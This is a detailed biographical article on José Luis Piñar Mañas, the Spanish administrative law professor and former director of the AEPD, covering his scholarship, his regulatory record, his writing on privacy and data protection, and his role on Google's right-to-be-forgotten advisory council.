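# José Luis Piñar Mañas: administrative law professor, Spanish data protection regulator and writer on digital rights

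## Who is José Luis Piñar Mañas, and how was he trained?

José Luis Piñar Mañas is a Spanish professor of administrative law, the law governing how public authorities act and how people can challenge them. From November 2002 to February 2007 he directed the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), Spain's independent data protection authority. He has taught at three Spanish universities and has practised law in Madrid since 1979.

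He matters to Spanish technology law partly because he has often served on the official and expert bodies that drafted it. According to *Dr José Luis Piñar*, a conference biography, he presides over the Public Law section of the General Codification Commission, an advisory body that prepares legislation for the Ministry of Justice, and that section drafted Spain's data protection statute. In 2020 the government also named him to the expert group that would write a Charter of Digital Rights. Both texts are collective work, so his membership does not show that he wrote any particular clause.

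Administrative law covers a good deal of ordinary life, including licences, fines, compulsory purchase, public contracts and the regulations that ministries issue beneath the level of statute. Unlike a private party, a public authority can usually take a decision and enforce it without going to a judge first, a privilege that Spanish lawyers call *autotutela*. A citizen who objects has to sue afterwards. The subject is therefore largely about the limits on public authorities, including whether they had the power to act, whether they followed the procedure and gave reasons, and whether a court can annul what they did.

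### Education and a first book on Italy

Piñar earned his law degree from the Universidad Complutense de Madrid in 1979. In 1984 he received a diploma in constitutional law and political science from the Centro de Estudios Constitucionales in Madrid, according to *José Luis Piñar*, his profile on the website of his law firm, CMS.

Piñar received his doctorate from the Universidad Complutense de Madrid in 1985, according to the university's *José Luis Piñar Mañas*. His thesis, *Las relaciones entre Estado y regiones en el ordenamiento italiano*, was on relations between the state and the regions in Italian law. CMS also gives 1985, as does *Prof. Dr. José-Luis Piñar is new Ethics Advisor in EoT*, an announcement by Eyes of Things, a European research project that he advised. The organisers of a Mexican conference on transparency gave 1986 in ITEI's *1er Congreso Internacional de Transparencia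 2012* (2012). The university's date is the most reliable because it awarded the degree, and the later date probably comes from a book with nearly the same title as the thesis, published in 1986.

Italy was a practical choice of subject. Spain's 1978 Constitution had allowed its regions to become self-governing "autonomous communities" but left much of the division of powers unsettled, so Spanish lawyers looked for models abroad. In *Estado y regiones en Italia*, Ignacio Torres Muro (1987) reviewed Piñar's book as one of several such studies, alongside work on the commerce clause in the United States and on German federalism. He liked the book's scepticism. Piñar thought that many Italian regions had artificial foundations and that the system had not yet reached a balance, and he wanted Spain to learn from Italy's mistakes as well as its successes.

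His argument about "national interest" gives a fair idea of how he worked. In Italy the national interest limited what regions could do, and the central government could easily stretch it to cover whatever ministries in Rome wanted. Piñar replied that the state apparatus does not own the national interest. He wrote that the opposite of the national interest is a non-national or anti-national interest, and a regional interest need be neither. On that reading, the government cannot defeat a region merely by showing that the region wants something different. Torres Muro found the constitutional reasoning a little forced but thought the argument was perhaps the book's most interesting contribution.

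Elsewhere Piñar compared legal texts with how officials applied them. Some Italian authors believed that the government could steer and coordinate the regions by administrative decision. Piñar held that only a statute could do this, and he pointed out that the government had seldom used administrative decisions for this purpose in almost fifteen years, which suggested that it had little faith in them. He was harsher about the government commissioner, the state's representative in each region. The Constitution provided for an officer of cooperation, but Piñar found that the commissioner had sharply reduced powers and mainly checked what the region did. He also criticized the Spanish Constitutional Court, calling it surprising that the court had allowed a single minister to decide by ministerial order which matters counted as "basic" and so bound the regions.

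He proposed cooperation as the remedy. He considered Italy's standing conference of state and regions a necessary but insufficient link, and he wanted reform of the state administration and a Senate that would represent the regions. Torres Muro agreed about the administration but doubted the Senate proposal, because the German Bundesrat, the upper house in which the state governments sit, grew out of a very particular history and would be hard to copy in Italy or Spain. He also regretted the lack of a concluding chapter.

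### Eduardo García de Enterría and the search for principles

Eduardo García de Enterría (1923–2013) wrote the prologue to the book. Piñar was his pupil and still calls him his *maestro*. García de Enterría was very highly regarded in Spanish public law. Civismo (2025), a Spanish think tank, credits him with proposing and then setting up the *Revista de Administración Pública*, which became a leading journal of the field. It also describes the group of pupils who gathered round him when he won his first chair, at Valladolid. Fernández Farreres (2014), in *Los juristas y la lucha por el derecho*, recalls that a fellow jurist, Luis María Díez-Picazo, called him simply a giant. His textbook with Fernández, *Curso de Derecho Administrativo I* (2026), was still being published thirteen years after his death.

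One of García de Enterría's best-known works began as a lecture at the University of Barcelona in the 1960s, on the struggle against the "immunities of power", meaning the areas of government action that judges declined to examine. He concluded that administrative power is by its nature open to review in court. He paid particular attention to regulations, the general rules that the executive itself makes. The law then reserved certain direct challenges to corporate bodies, and he saw no justification for that. He also rejected the idea that governments could protect a regulation from review by calling it a political act. Where no statute forbade what a regulation did, he argued that judges could annul it under the general principles of law.

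Such principles include proportionality, good faith and the rule that nobody may judge their own case. They bind whether or not a statute spells them out. The statement of method that García de Enterría wrote in 1961 for his chair at the Complutense contains his fullest account of why scholars should look for them. Piñar quoted the passage at length in *Derecho e innovación tecnológica* (2018), a lecture in which he applied it to the regulation of new technology.

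García de Enterría argued that jurists, unlike astronomers, change what they study by writing about it, because judges and legislators take up their ideas. The kind of scholarship they do therefore matters. One kind annotates and classifies the statutes in force. Against it he cited a famous taunt by the nineteenth-century German jurist Julius von Kirchmann, that three words of correction from the legislator turn whole libraries into rubbish. He thought the taunt would be unanswerable if legal science were only commentary. But people still read the great jurists long after the statutes of their day have gone, so their work must have contained something that survived repeal. He identified this as the principles that connect one legal institution with another, and he thought the scholar's job was to uncover them.

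He offered Roman law as proof. Other ancient peoples may have had better statutes, he argued, but the Romans were the first to reason from principles, which made their law more lasting and even more certain than any closed code. The example supports him less clearly than he suggested, because the Roman jurists' writings reached later Europe largely through Justinian's compilation, which had the force of legislation. A defender of statutes would also expect reliance on principles to make law less certain, since judges can disagree far more about what good faith demands than about what an article of a statute means.

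García de Enterría (1963), in *Reflexiones sobre la ley y los principios generales del derecho*, argued against the positivist view that law is what the legislator enacts. Statutes cannot anticipate every situation they will govern, and their meaning changes as interpreters move away from the original legislator's intent. Judges have to make value judgments when they apply a statute, so principles come into play before interpretation begins, and case law becomes a source of law in its own right. This gives judges considerable power, which is a problem in a democracy. The objection was weaker in Spain in 1963, when Franco's government made the rules without a freely elected parliament.

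### University posts

Piñar began his teaching career at the Complutense as *profesor titular*, a tenured lecturer below the rank of full professor. He then won the chair of administrative law at the Universidad de Castilla-La Mancha, a public university south of Madrid, and served as dean of its law faculty. He later moved to Universidad CEU San Pablo, a private Catholic university in Madrid, where he was also a professor and, for a time, dean. His biographies do not give precise dates for these moves. His term as dean at CEU San Pablo had ended by the autumn of 2008, and he was its vice-rector for international relations in November 2012. By 2018 he had left that post and held the university's Google Chair on Privacy, Society and Innovation.

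As of 2026, he probably holds three posts: consultant in the technology and media department of CMS Albiñana & Suárez de Lezo, the Madrid office of CMS; professor at CEU San Pablo; and chair of the Public Law section of the Codification Commission. The law firm post is the best attested. His CMS profile, online in June 2026, lists all three, but parts of it are older, since it mentions an award from 2018 and then another from "this year". Best Lawyers' *José Luis Piñar*, a directory entry, also lists CMS as his current firm. The conference biography, which dates from 2023 or later because it includes a book from that year, also lists the CEU San Pablo and Codification Commission posts. The CMS profile also lists him as a professor at Castilla-La Mancha, but he had been on leave from there since at least 2018, keeping the rank while he taught in Madrid.

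### What he worked on before 2002

Apart from the Italian book, his early work dealt with state institutions and bodies closely connected to them. In 1992 he and Andrea Orsi Battaglini, an Italian professor of public law, edited *Scientific Research in Spain*, a volume of essays in English on the constitutional, administrative and financial problems of research, which Nomos published in Baden-Baden. He and Alicia Real Pérez wrote a monograph on the law of foundations, the charitable bodies that manage an endowment for a public purpose, and it won the San Raimundo de Peñafort prize of Spain's Royal Academy of Jurisprudence and Legislation in 1997. He also advised the European Union on public contracts, but his biographies don't say when, and some of that work may fall outside this period.

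None of these works was about data protection. The earliest piece on the subject that his biographies single out is a 2006 article on the case law of the European Court of Justice, published when he had been running the agency for more than three years. The lists are selective, so a minor earlier paper may exist. Still, he seems to have come to the field as a generalist in administrative law. That was reasonable preparation, because the head of a data protection authority spends much of their time on inspections, procedures, fines and the reasons for them, and has to defend the results before the administrative courts.

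### The Spanish right to data protection

The right to data protection is a person's fundamental right to control how information about them is collected and used. German and Spanish lawyers also call it informational self-determination, a term that became famous when Germany's Constitutional Court used it in a 1983 judgment on the national census. Spain had recognised data protection as a separate constitutional right for almost exactly two years when Piñar took over the AEPD.

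The text behind it, Article 18.4 of the 1978 Constitution, is much older. It requires Parliament to limit the use of computing so as to protect people's honour, their privacy and the full exercise of their rights. It does not mention personal data or expressly grant a right to control them. Parliament did not pass a data protection law until 1992, fourteen years later. Pablo Lucas Murillo de la Cueva (2007), in *Perspectivas del derecho a la autodeterminación informativa*, observed that other countries had started to react in the early 1970s, and that concern for liberty was not what finally moved Spain. Spain needed the law to join the Schengen area, in which European states gave up checks at their shared borders. Parliament replaced it with a fuller law in 1999.

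On 30 November 2000, in judgment 292/2000, the Constitutional Court held that Article 18.4 of the Constitution contained an autonomous right to data protection. Article 10.2 requires Spanish courts to interpret fundamental rights in the light of the international treaties Spain has ratified, so the judges read Article 18.4 together with the Council of Europe's Convention 108 on personal data. Lucas Murillo de la Cueva wrote that earlier developments had prepared the way for the ruling. Scholars had argued for years that privacy and control over data were different things, the European Court of Human Rights had decided two cases that year that supported the same conclusion, and the EU's new Charter of Fundamental Rights treated data protection as a right of its own.

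Because the right to data protection is separate from privacy, people can object when a company buys their details and combines them into a profile, even if nobody has revealed anything intimate. A right that protects only secrets would be of little use to them, since an address or shopping habits may not be secret. Some scholars criticised the judgment for resting the right on Article 18.4 and for how the Court defined it. The criticism has some merit, because the article reads as an instruction to Parliament. But a pupil of García de Enterría would have been comfortable with the Court's method, which was to find the general right that a narrow text was meant to serve.

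As Lucas Murillo de la Cueva set it out, anyone who wants to use personal data needs one of two justifications, either the free and informed consent of the person concerned or a law that permits the use. Even then the person keeps a set of powers:

- to be told when someone collects the data, and to find out which files exist
- to see the data, correct mistakes and have data deleted that nobody should be holding
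- to object, in some circumstances, to a use for which the law does not require consent
- to be free of harm from decisions that rest solely on a computer-generated profile
- to obtain compensation, and to have the protection of a specialised public body

That specialised body is the AEPD, which has operated since 1994. Its inspectors can look for misuse of data that people have not noticed and so rarely sue over. Lucas Murillo de la Cueva, writing just after Piñar left the agency, thought that most citizens still did not understand what others could do with their data, and he noted how few complaints reached the agency or the judges. The agency has to be independent because the state is itself among the largest holders of personal data, and Lucas Murillo de la Cueva judged the record of public administrations unsatisfactory almost fifteen years after the first law. Ordinary courts review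 the agency's decisions, as they do those of any other public authority.

The reach of the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) has grown with technology. In September 2026, it announced in *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA* (2026) that it had formally warned a company that was considering an AI tool to screen job applicants' CVs. Spain now imposes more data protection sanctions than any other EU country, according to ElHuffPost's *España es el país de la UE que más sanciona* (2026). The agency's current president, Lorenzo Cotino, saw this as a reason for reflection more than pride, and is considering a strategy that would avoid disproportionate action in minor cases.

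## What did he do as a data protection regulator from 2002 to 2007?

Piñar's biographies say he started in November 2002, which is consistent with the official gazette. His predecessor, Juan Manuel Fernández López, signed the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 10 de octubre de 2002* (2002) as director. By 21 February 2003 Piñar was signing in his place, in a job notice in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2003).

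Royal Decree 283/2007 ended his time in office on 23 February 2007. The day before, he was still signing a staff appointment, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2007). The decree appeared three days after its date in the Boletín's *Acuerdo de 13 de febrero de 2007, de la Comisión Permanente* (2007), a page of notices titled after the first one. It almost certainly did not dismiss him, since it cites the article on expiry and resignation, and his four-year term had run out about three months earlier.

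### How the law protected the director

The agency's statute, the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 428/1993, de 26 de marzo* (1993), required the government to appoint the director from the members of the agency's Consultative Council, on the justice minister's proposal. Parliament, the regions, the municipalities, the universities, consumers, business and the Royal Academy of History each proposed members of the council. This restricted the government's choice only weakly, because the minister also proposed a member. The government had appointed Fernández López from the council in the same way, in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Real Decreto 498/1998, de 27 de marzo* (1998).

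The director served a four-year term and took instructions from nobody. The government could remove him early only for a serious breach of duty, incapacity, holding an incompatible post or a conviction for an intentional crime, and only after opening formal proceedings and hearing the rest of the council. These protections mattered in April 2004, when a Socialist government replaced the conservative one that had appointed Piñar. He stayed until his term ended. The agency was less independent financially, because the ministries had to approve its budget and staff numbers.

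### From complaint to fine

The agency's powers came from the *Ley Orgánica 15/1999, de 13 de diciembre* (1999), the data protection law then in force. It covered companies and public bodies but exempted files that people kept for purely personal or domestic purposes, classified files, and files for investigating terrorism and serious organised crime.

A case usually began with a complaint, though the agency could also open one on its own initiative. Inspectors then gathered evidence. With the director's authorisation, they could enter the premises where a company kept its data, examine the equipment and demand documents. A power dating from 1993 also let them have programs run and study the documentation to work out which algorithms processed the data. Obstructing the inspectors was a separate infringement.

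If the evidence pointed to a breach, the director opened sanction proceedings. An official known as the instructor ran the case and sent a reasoned proposal to the director, who made the decision. Spanish law requires different bodies to investigate and to punish, but the separation here was weak because the director both opened and decided cases, and the instructor worked in the inspection department, which reported to the director.

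Fines ran from about €600 to €60,000 for minor infringements, up to €300,000 for serious ones and up to €600,000 for very serious ones. The director could not fine public bodies, only declare that they had broken the law and ask for disciplinary action against the officials responsible. People who had asked unsuccessfully to see, correct or delete their data could use a separate procedure, in which the agency had six months to rule.

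The losing side could then sue in the Audiencia Nacional, a national court in Madrid, and some cases went on to the Supreme Court. The courts were the main check on the director, who held a lot of power.

Even quite small matters could lead to sanction proceedings. On 24 December 2005 someone emailed a Christmas greeting to everyone in their address book, which exposed dozens of addresses. One recipient complained in January, and the agency opened proceedings. The sender explained that the email program had stored the man's address automatically, that the message had reached him by accident and that they had since deleted the address (Agencia Española de Protección de Datos, 2008).

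In 2006, under Piñar, the agency upheld a claim by a person who had left the Catholic Church and ordered the Archbishopric of Valencia to note the departure beside the person's entry in the baptismal register. The Audiencia Nacional sided with the agency in October 2007, after Piñar had left. The Supreme Court overturned that judgment in September 2008, holding that baptismal registers were not "files" in the legal sense because their entries follow the date of baptism and are hard to search by name. That reasoning is debatable, since parishes do find entries when someone needs a baptismal certificate, but the agency went on to lose similar cases.

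### The workload and the complaints about it

The agency grew quickly under Piñar, and its caseload grew faster. The figures below come from the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos' *Memoria 2003* (2004) and *Memoria 2006* (2007), which cover his first and last full years.

| | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | nearly 600 handled | 1,282 opened |
| Sanction proceedings opened against private bodies | 163 | 281 |
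| Proceedings opened against public bodies | 28 | 103 |
| Claims by people refused access, correction or deletion | 568 | 632 |
| Data files on the public register at year end | 405,649 | 815,093 |
| Budget | €4.8 million | €9.8 million |
| Staff posts | 92 | 113 |

The agency began even fewer inspection actions before he arrived. The Ministerio de Hacienda counted 405 in 2001. Fines in 2003 came to €8,372,379.74, well above the agency's budget for that year.

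The agency doesn't seem to have become much readier to prosecute between the two years in the table. In both, there were roughly three proceedings for every ten investigations, although the two reports count investigations differently. More people were complaining, and Parliament had widened the agency's remit in 2003 to cover unsolicited commercial email, cookies and telephone subscribers' data. Telecoms and finance together accounted for 56% of investigations in 2006. Most of the financial cases concerned unpaid debts, particularly people's inclusion on the lists of defaulters that lenders consult.

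Critics saw the agency mainly as a body that handed out fines. In its 2003 report, the agency conceded that this view might have "some justification" but said it did not match reality, citing its register of files and the 31,497 enquiries it had answered that year. The enquiries support its reply, but the register is weaker evidence because registration was a legal duty and failing to register was an infringement.

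The agency also blamed the fear on people who, it said, were sending alarming messages about the law to small businesses and professionals for profit. It worked with the chambers of commerce and the Ministry of Economy to counter those messages.

The more damaging complaint was about delay. By the end of Piñar's term, just over 1,000 sanction files were waiting, and the Ombudsman had complained about the time the agency took to protect a fundamental right. Under his successor, Artemi Rallo, the agency more or less admitted the problem in its response, proposing a budget increase of about 45% for 2008 and seeking to almost double its staff over the following years. In his foreword to the 2003 report, Piñar had welcomed an increase from 72 posts to 92 but warned that it took no account of the agency's new duties.

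The European Commission found fault with the law he had to apply. In a 2003 report on how member states had implemented the 1995 Data Protection Directive, it called Spain's treatment of legitimate interests peculiar. The Directive let companies use data without consent where their interests outweighed the person's, but Spain largely confined this to a few cases, such as credit reporting and data from public sources. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the Spanish restriction in 2011. The Commission also noted that Spain had not written the Directive's exemption for journalism into its law. The agency answered that the Constitutional Court's case law amply covered the point.

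### Cameras, schools and published decisions

Piñar adopted Instruction 1/2006, on video surveillance, on 8 November 2006. An instruction was a set of rules the director used to adapt the general law to a particular kind of data use. The agency had been receiving more complaints about cameras and more registrations of camera files, and the 1999 law had no article on cameras.

The instruction treated a recognisable image as personal data. Whoever ran the cameras had to put up a clearly visible sign and delete recordings within a month. They could use cameras only if less intrusive means would not work. Cameras on private property could film the street only where this was unavoidable. A system that showed live pictures without recording them created no file to register, but it still needed a sign.

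Deciding who could film at all was harder. Since nobody can collect written consent from every passer-by, the camera's owner needed a statute that permitted the filming. The agency's lawyers found one for registered private security companies, one for banks and one for businesses that the Interior Ministry had ordered to take security measures. Employers could film staff if they told them about it and used the images for nothing else. Everyone else needed consent. A shopkeeper's camera was therefore unlawful without the customers' agreement unless a registered security company installed it and gave notice of the contract, a distinction that followed from the statutes but did little for the customers' privacy.

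Parliament relaxed the rule on security companies in 2009 for cameras that were not connected to an alarm centre. The GDPR and Article 22 of Spain's 2018 data protection law have since replaced the 2006 instruction. Article 22 keeps its main practical requirements, the sign and the one-month limit.

He also used inspections that carried no threat of a fine. The agency examined a whole sector, published what was wrong and recommended changes. Piñar promised Congress an inspection of schools, and inspectors visited 61, both public and private. They found that schools generally did not tell parents what would happen to their data, that many collected more than they needed and that nearly half had never registered their files. The agency presented the results in January 2007 and sent advice for pupils to more than 14,000 schools. The 61 schools were chosen to show what kinds of fault existed,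 so the results are not a reliable measure of how common those faults were nationally. Registrations rose noticeably in tourism and hospitality after the agency inspected those sectors, which is some evidence that the method worked there.

Another, more technical change probably did as much good. Until the end of 2003 the agency had no legal authority to publish its decisions as it made them, so companies had to wait for the annual report to learn how it interpreted the law. Lawyers who advised companies had repeatedly asked for this to change. The agency proposed an amendment, which Parliament passed, and from January 2004 the agency could post its decisions online. In 2003 it also began work on the regulation needed to fill in the details of the 1999 law, but the government didn't approve it until December 2007, after Piñar had left.

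### The Article 29 Working Party

Piñar was vice-chair of the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the data protection authorities of the EU member states and was named after the article of the 1995 Directive that created it. It advised the European Commission and issued joint opinions that were influential but not binding. CMS lists the post without dates, and other biographies give his start date as either 2003 or 2004. The group decided collectively, so its opinions should not count as his own work.

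Several of those opinions dealt with American demands for European data after the attacks of September 2001. The United States required airlines to hand over passengers' booking records, and an airline that complied risked breaking European law. In January 2004 the Working Party concluded that the American promises about how officials would treat the records were not good enough. The Commission accepted them anyway that May. The Court of Justice annulled the arrangement in 2006 because the EU had used the wrong legal basis, and did not rule on the privacy objections.

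The other large dispute concerned SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In June 2006 newspapers revealed that SWIFT had been giving the US Treasury access to these messages for terrorism investigations. In November the Working Party found that SWIFT had broken European data protection law and that the banks using it shared responsibility, because customers had not known about the transfers.

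Piñar's agency, the AEPD, led the Working Party's task force on enforcement, which organised the first joint investigation by all the European authorities. It examined private health insurers, and the results came in 2007.

### The Ibero-American Data Protection Network

The Ibero-American Data Protection Network began in June 2003 with a declaration at La Antigua, Guatemala. Piñar became its first president because the AEPD held both the presidency and the permanent secretariat. CMS also calls him the founder, which is reasonable because he led the agency that drove the project, though the declaration was a joint act. That November, the heads of state and government at the Ibero-American summit in Santa Cruz de la Sierra, Bolivia, endorsed the network and described data protection as a fundamental right.

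Spain had commercial as well as legal reasons for the project, as the agency acknowledged in 2003, citing Spanish companies' investments in the region. European law restricted transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection, so a Spanish telephone company that wanted to run its customer service from Lima or Santiago needed the director's authorisation, usually based on standard contract clauses. Of the 31 requests made and approved in 2006, 18 were for Latin America, including seven for Chile and four each for Colombia and Peru. If a country obtained a European Commission decision that its law gave adequate protection, companies could skip this step.

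By the end of 2006 the network had produced papers on harmonising legislation, on self-regulation and on health data. The AEPD had advised several governments on draft laws and signed cooperation agreements with Mexican institutions. FIIAPP, a Spanish public foundation, had agreed to handle the network's logistics. Some countries had begun studying what they would need for an adequacy decision. Argentina was still the only Latin American country that had one, and its 2003 decision came too early to be credited to the network. In 2019 the network adopted recommendations on the use of personal data in AI, and in 2023 its members began a coordinated action on ChatGPT.

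## What has he argued about privacy since leaving the agency?

Piñar set out his views on privacy most fully in the lecture that opened his university's academic year on 18 September 2008, nineteen months after he left the AEPD. Universidad CEU San Pablo published it as *¿Existe la privacidad?* ("Does privacy exist?"). He was responding to Scott McNealy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who reportedly said in 1999 that people had no privacy and should get over it. Piñar thought privacy still existed, but that people were losing it and legislation alone would not save it.

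He began by citing a poll that he said showed over 80% of Spaniards were very or fairly worried about how others used their data. The figures in his footnote add up to 71%, which is still a large majority.

### Privacy as control

Piñar used the word *privacidad*, which some Spanish speakers dislike as an import from English, because the older word *intimidad* covers less. He followed Alan Westin, an American scholar who in 1967 had defined privacy as control over information about oneself. On this view a person decides what to reveal, when and to whom, and does not give up privacy by telling somebody something. Piñar cited a recent Supreme Court judgment against a celebrity magazine that had secretly photographed a singer on her own estate. She had consented to photographs before, but the judges held that her consent did not cover later ones.

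He disagreed with James Whitman, an American legal scholar who had argued that European privacy law protects dignity, particularly a person's public image, while American privacy law protects liberty, particularly the home against the state. Piñar replied that the idea of control came from Westin, an American, and that both dignity and liberty depend on it. This only partly answers Whitman, because he was comparing what the two legal systems protect, and a scholar's definition is weak evidence of that.

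### What threatens it

Piñar listed five sources of pressure on privacy: freedom of expression, public access to information, the market, security policy and crime. He thought the last three had often become outright threats and that technology made all five worse. Some of his examples were speculative, such as a Microsoft patent application for a system that would monitor computer users' heart rate and facial expression. Others had already happened. Germans had just learned that €850 would buy more than six million items of personal data, including bank account numbers. The British government had lost a device with data on 84,000 prisoners, and Italy had briefly put every taxpayer's income tax details online.

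He was more worried that people were coming to accept surveillance as necessary for their safety. He rejected the old argument that anyone who wants privacy must have something to hide, arguing that people who know they may be watched stop acting spontaneously and so are less free. He also said that people fail to notice most intrusions, and told his audience he was sure that the privacy of everyone in the room had been threatened or violated that day. Some of the data collection he described was legal, including the transfers of airline and bank data to the United States that he had dealt with as a regulator.

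In the lecture, Piñar mentioned the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who held that too much privacy harms society and that the general interest should count for more, but he did not really answer Etzioni's argument. That is a gap, since the hardest cases are those where the police or a hospital has a good reason to want the data.

### What law can do

Piñar said individuals have to protect themselves first. But he also looked to the law to protect them because, he said, they can do little about data collection they do not see and usually cannot take back what they have disclosed.

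His account of data protection law starts from the idea that anyone who processes personal data is handling something that belongs to someone else. Whoever processes the data therefore needs consent or another legal basis, may use the data only for the stated purpose, should take no more than that purpose requires and must keep it secure. People's rights over their own data follow from the same idea. His teacher García de Enterría recommended this kind of reasoning from principle. The property metaphor has limits, though, because much personal data, such as a family's genetic data, concerns more than one person.

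He then turned to critics of privacy laws. The political scientists Colin Bennett and Charles Raab thought such laws could only marginally affect the growth of surveillance, and the sociologist James Rule thought governments often used them to make new surveillance look legitimate. Piñar conceded that the critics were partly right but still believed in legislation, partly because judges can develop it. His best example was a German case from February 2008. North Rhine-Westphalia had allowed its intelligence service to secretly install spyware on suspects' computers. The Constitutional Court struck down the power and recognised a new right to the confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems. The state may now search a computer remotely only where there is evidence of a concrete danger to life, limb, liberty or the foundations of the state.

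Beyond statutes and courts, he recommended:

- codes of conduct written by industry
- stronger data protection authorities, and international enforcement against offenders in countries with no privacy law
- privacy impact assessments, which identify the risks of a new technology or a proposed law before anyone adopts it
- privacy by design, which means building safeguards into a computer system from the start

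The last two are the most useful, because they don't rely on people noticing an intrusion and complaining. The case for industry codes is weaker. Piñar called them extraordinarily useful and pointed to the United States, which relied on them heavily, but by his own figures security failures there had affected more than 234 million files since 2005. He ended by saying that perhaps there was still time to preserve privacy.

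### Security and transparency

A year later Piñar and Pablo Lucas Murillo de la Cueva, the Supreme Court judge whose account of the right appears earlier, published *El derecho a la autodeterminación informativa* (2009), a short book containing a study by each. Lucas Murillo de la Cueva wrote of "informational self-determination" and Piñar of "data protection", but they meant the same right and agreed that it is separate from *intimidad*. Lucas Murillo de la Cueva concentrated on consent and on where the 2007 regulation might have gaps in dealing with it, while Piñar gave more space to independent supervision.

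In the last part of his study, on conflicts with other rights, Piñar denied that data protection contradicts either security or access to public information. He noticed that Spanish authorities overrode privacy when they wanted information about citizens for security reasons, but cited it as a reason to refuse when citizens wanted information from them. He accused public bodies of using data protection as a pretext and called for a transparency law, which almost every other EU country already had.

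Spain's parliament passed a transparency law in December 2013, and in 2014 Piñar directed a collective volume on the subject, *Transparencia, acceso a la información y protección de datos*. When access to information conflicts with data protection, the law applies different rules to different kinds of data. Officials normally release data that merely identify people in connection with a public body's work. They need express consent to release data on someone's ideology, religion or union membership, unless the person has already made it public. For most other data, they weigh the public interest in disclosure against the person's rights. These rules fit his view that data protection should be an exception to access and not a general bar, although they leave the weighing to the officials whose motives he had questioned.

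### Efficient administration and linked databases

Piñar found a similar conflict inside the administration. In *Administración electrónica y protección de datos personales* (2011), an article based on a talk he gave in May 2008, he discussed Spain's 2007 law on electronic access to public services. It gave people a right to deal with public authorities online and a right not to hand over documents that an authority already had. The second right saves people a lot of queueing, but it works only if authorities can look into each other's databases. If they can do that freely, they can also assemble a very detailed picture of anyone.

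His example was the photocopy of the identity card, which until 2006 people had to attach to many applications to central government. A decree that year abolished the requirement and let officials check a person's details in an electronic verification system if the person consented, which they could do on the receipt for their application. Piñar approved of this. The consent was fairly meaningful, since someone who refused could still prove their identity on paper. Since 2018, however, Spanish authorities have been able to consult such documents unless the person objects.

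In November 2000, the Constitutional Court had annulled a provision of the 1999 data protection law that let the administration authorise itself, by regulation, to pass data from one authority to another for a different purpose. The Court ruled that only Parliament may restrict a fundamental right. Piñar thought the 2007 law respected that ruling. He also cited a 2003 warning from the Article 29 Working Party that online government should not become a smokescreen for linking databases generally.

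The article also raises a problem that consent does not solve. In an electronic auction for a public contract, software ranks the bids by formula, and the most advantageous bid overall wins, even if it is not the cheapest. Piñar observed that the program, rather than the authority, may then shape the decision.

### The GDPR and accountability

In 2016, the year the EU adopted the GDPR, Piñar directed *Reglamento General de Protección de Datos*, a collective commentary subtitled "towards a new European model of privacy". His CV, *Dr José Luis Piñar*, also lists him as director of *Privacidad en un mundo global* (2023). In Spanish academic publishing, a director is roughly a general editor, who chooses the plan and the contributors. The contributors are responsible for their own chapters, so these volumes are better evidence of which topics he thought important than of his views on them.

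The "new model" in the subtitle draws heavily on accountability, the duty to comply with the rules and be able to show it. Under the 1999 law, the AEPD learned from registrations that a data file existed, but very little about how the company treated the people in it. The GDPR dropped the general duty to register and made organisations do more of the compliance work themselves.

A hospital that plans to analyse patients' records with new software, for instance, must identify its legal basis and record what it does with the data. If the risk to patients is likely to be high, it must first carry out an impact assessment, and consult the authority if it cannot reduce the risk. It also needs a data protection officer. If an inspector asks for evidence that the hospital has complied, failing to produce it is itself a breach. The system's weakness is that an organisation can produce excellent paperwork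 and still treat people badly.

Piñar recommended impact assessments and privacy by design in 2008, and both later became legal duties under the GDPR, though this does not show that he influenced the regulation. In the lecture he credited both ideas to others, citing Canadian practice and a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Marc Langheinrich.

### The Google chair

From June 2012 Piñar held the Google Chair on Privacy, Society and Innovation at CEU San Pablo, where he was already a professor. It was the first chair of its kind that Google had created in Europe. A company chair in Spain is a sponsored programme of research and events, and Google and the university backed this one jointly. In the university's *Memoria 2012-2017*, a report on the chair's first five years, Piñar thanked both and wrote that the chair could not have met its goals without them. It is unclear how much Google paid.

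Google also helped oversee the chair. Its policy director for Spain and Portugal sat on the five-member monitoring committee with Piñar, the rector, a law firm partner and a professor from another university. Google's policy directors sat on the five-member juries for the chair's €2,000 research prize. The first prize went to a study of the right to be forgotten. The justice minister presented it in March 2014, while Google was fighting the AEPD over that right at the Court of Justice. The arrangement was awkward, though nothing suggests that it affected the result.

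The programme was fairly broad. By 2017 it had held fifteen seminars and five international conferences with more than a hundred speakers. They included Google's privacy lawyers and engineers, but also the European Data Protection Supervisor, the head of a Spanish consumer association and Stefano Rodotà, the former Italian regulator whose warnings about surveillance Piñar had quoted throughout his 2008 lecture.

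In the 2017 report Piñar wrote of a necessary balance between innovation, technology and privacy, which sounds milder than the lecture. He was reporting to a sponsor, which may explain the difference. His connection with the company has continued, and his CV lists him as chair of the board of the South EU Google Data Governance Chair.

### Google Spain and the Advisory Council

Google's dispute with the AEPD began with two notices that the newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed in 1998, announcing a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social security debts. In 2010 Costeja complained to the agency that a Google search for his name still brought up the notices. The agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had published them lawfully, but ordered Google to remove the links. Google sued, and the Audiencia Nacional referred the case to the Court of Justice. Piñar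 had left the agency three years before it ruled on the complaint.

The Court ruled against Google on 13 May 2014. It held that a search engine decides how and why it processes the personal data on the pages it lists, so it has duties of its own under data protection law. People can ask it to remove links from the results of a search for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, even when the original page is true and lawful. The page stays online, and other searches can still find it. The request may fail if the person's role in public life gives the public a strong interest in the information. Constellation Research's *The Google Advisory Council* quotes Martine Reicherts, then the EU's justice commissioner, stressing that the right always has to be balanced against others, such as freedom of expression.

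Google now had to judge these requests itself, and that month it appointed eight outside advisers. They included Piñar, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former German justice minister. This Advisory Council held seven public meetings around Europe. At the Madrid meeting, the head of Spain's association of privacy professionals was among those who doubted that a private company should make such decisions at all.

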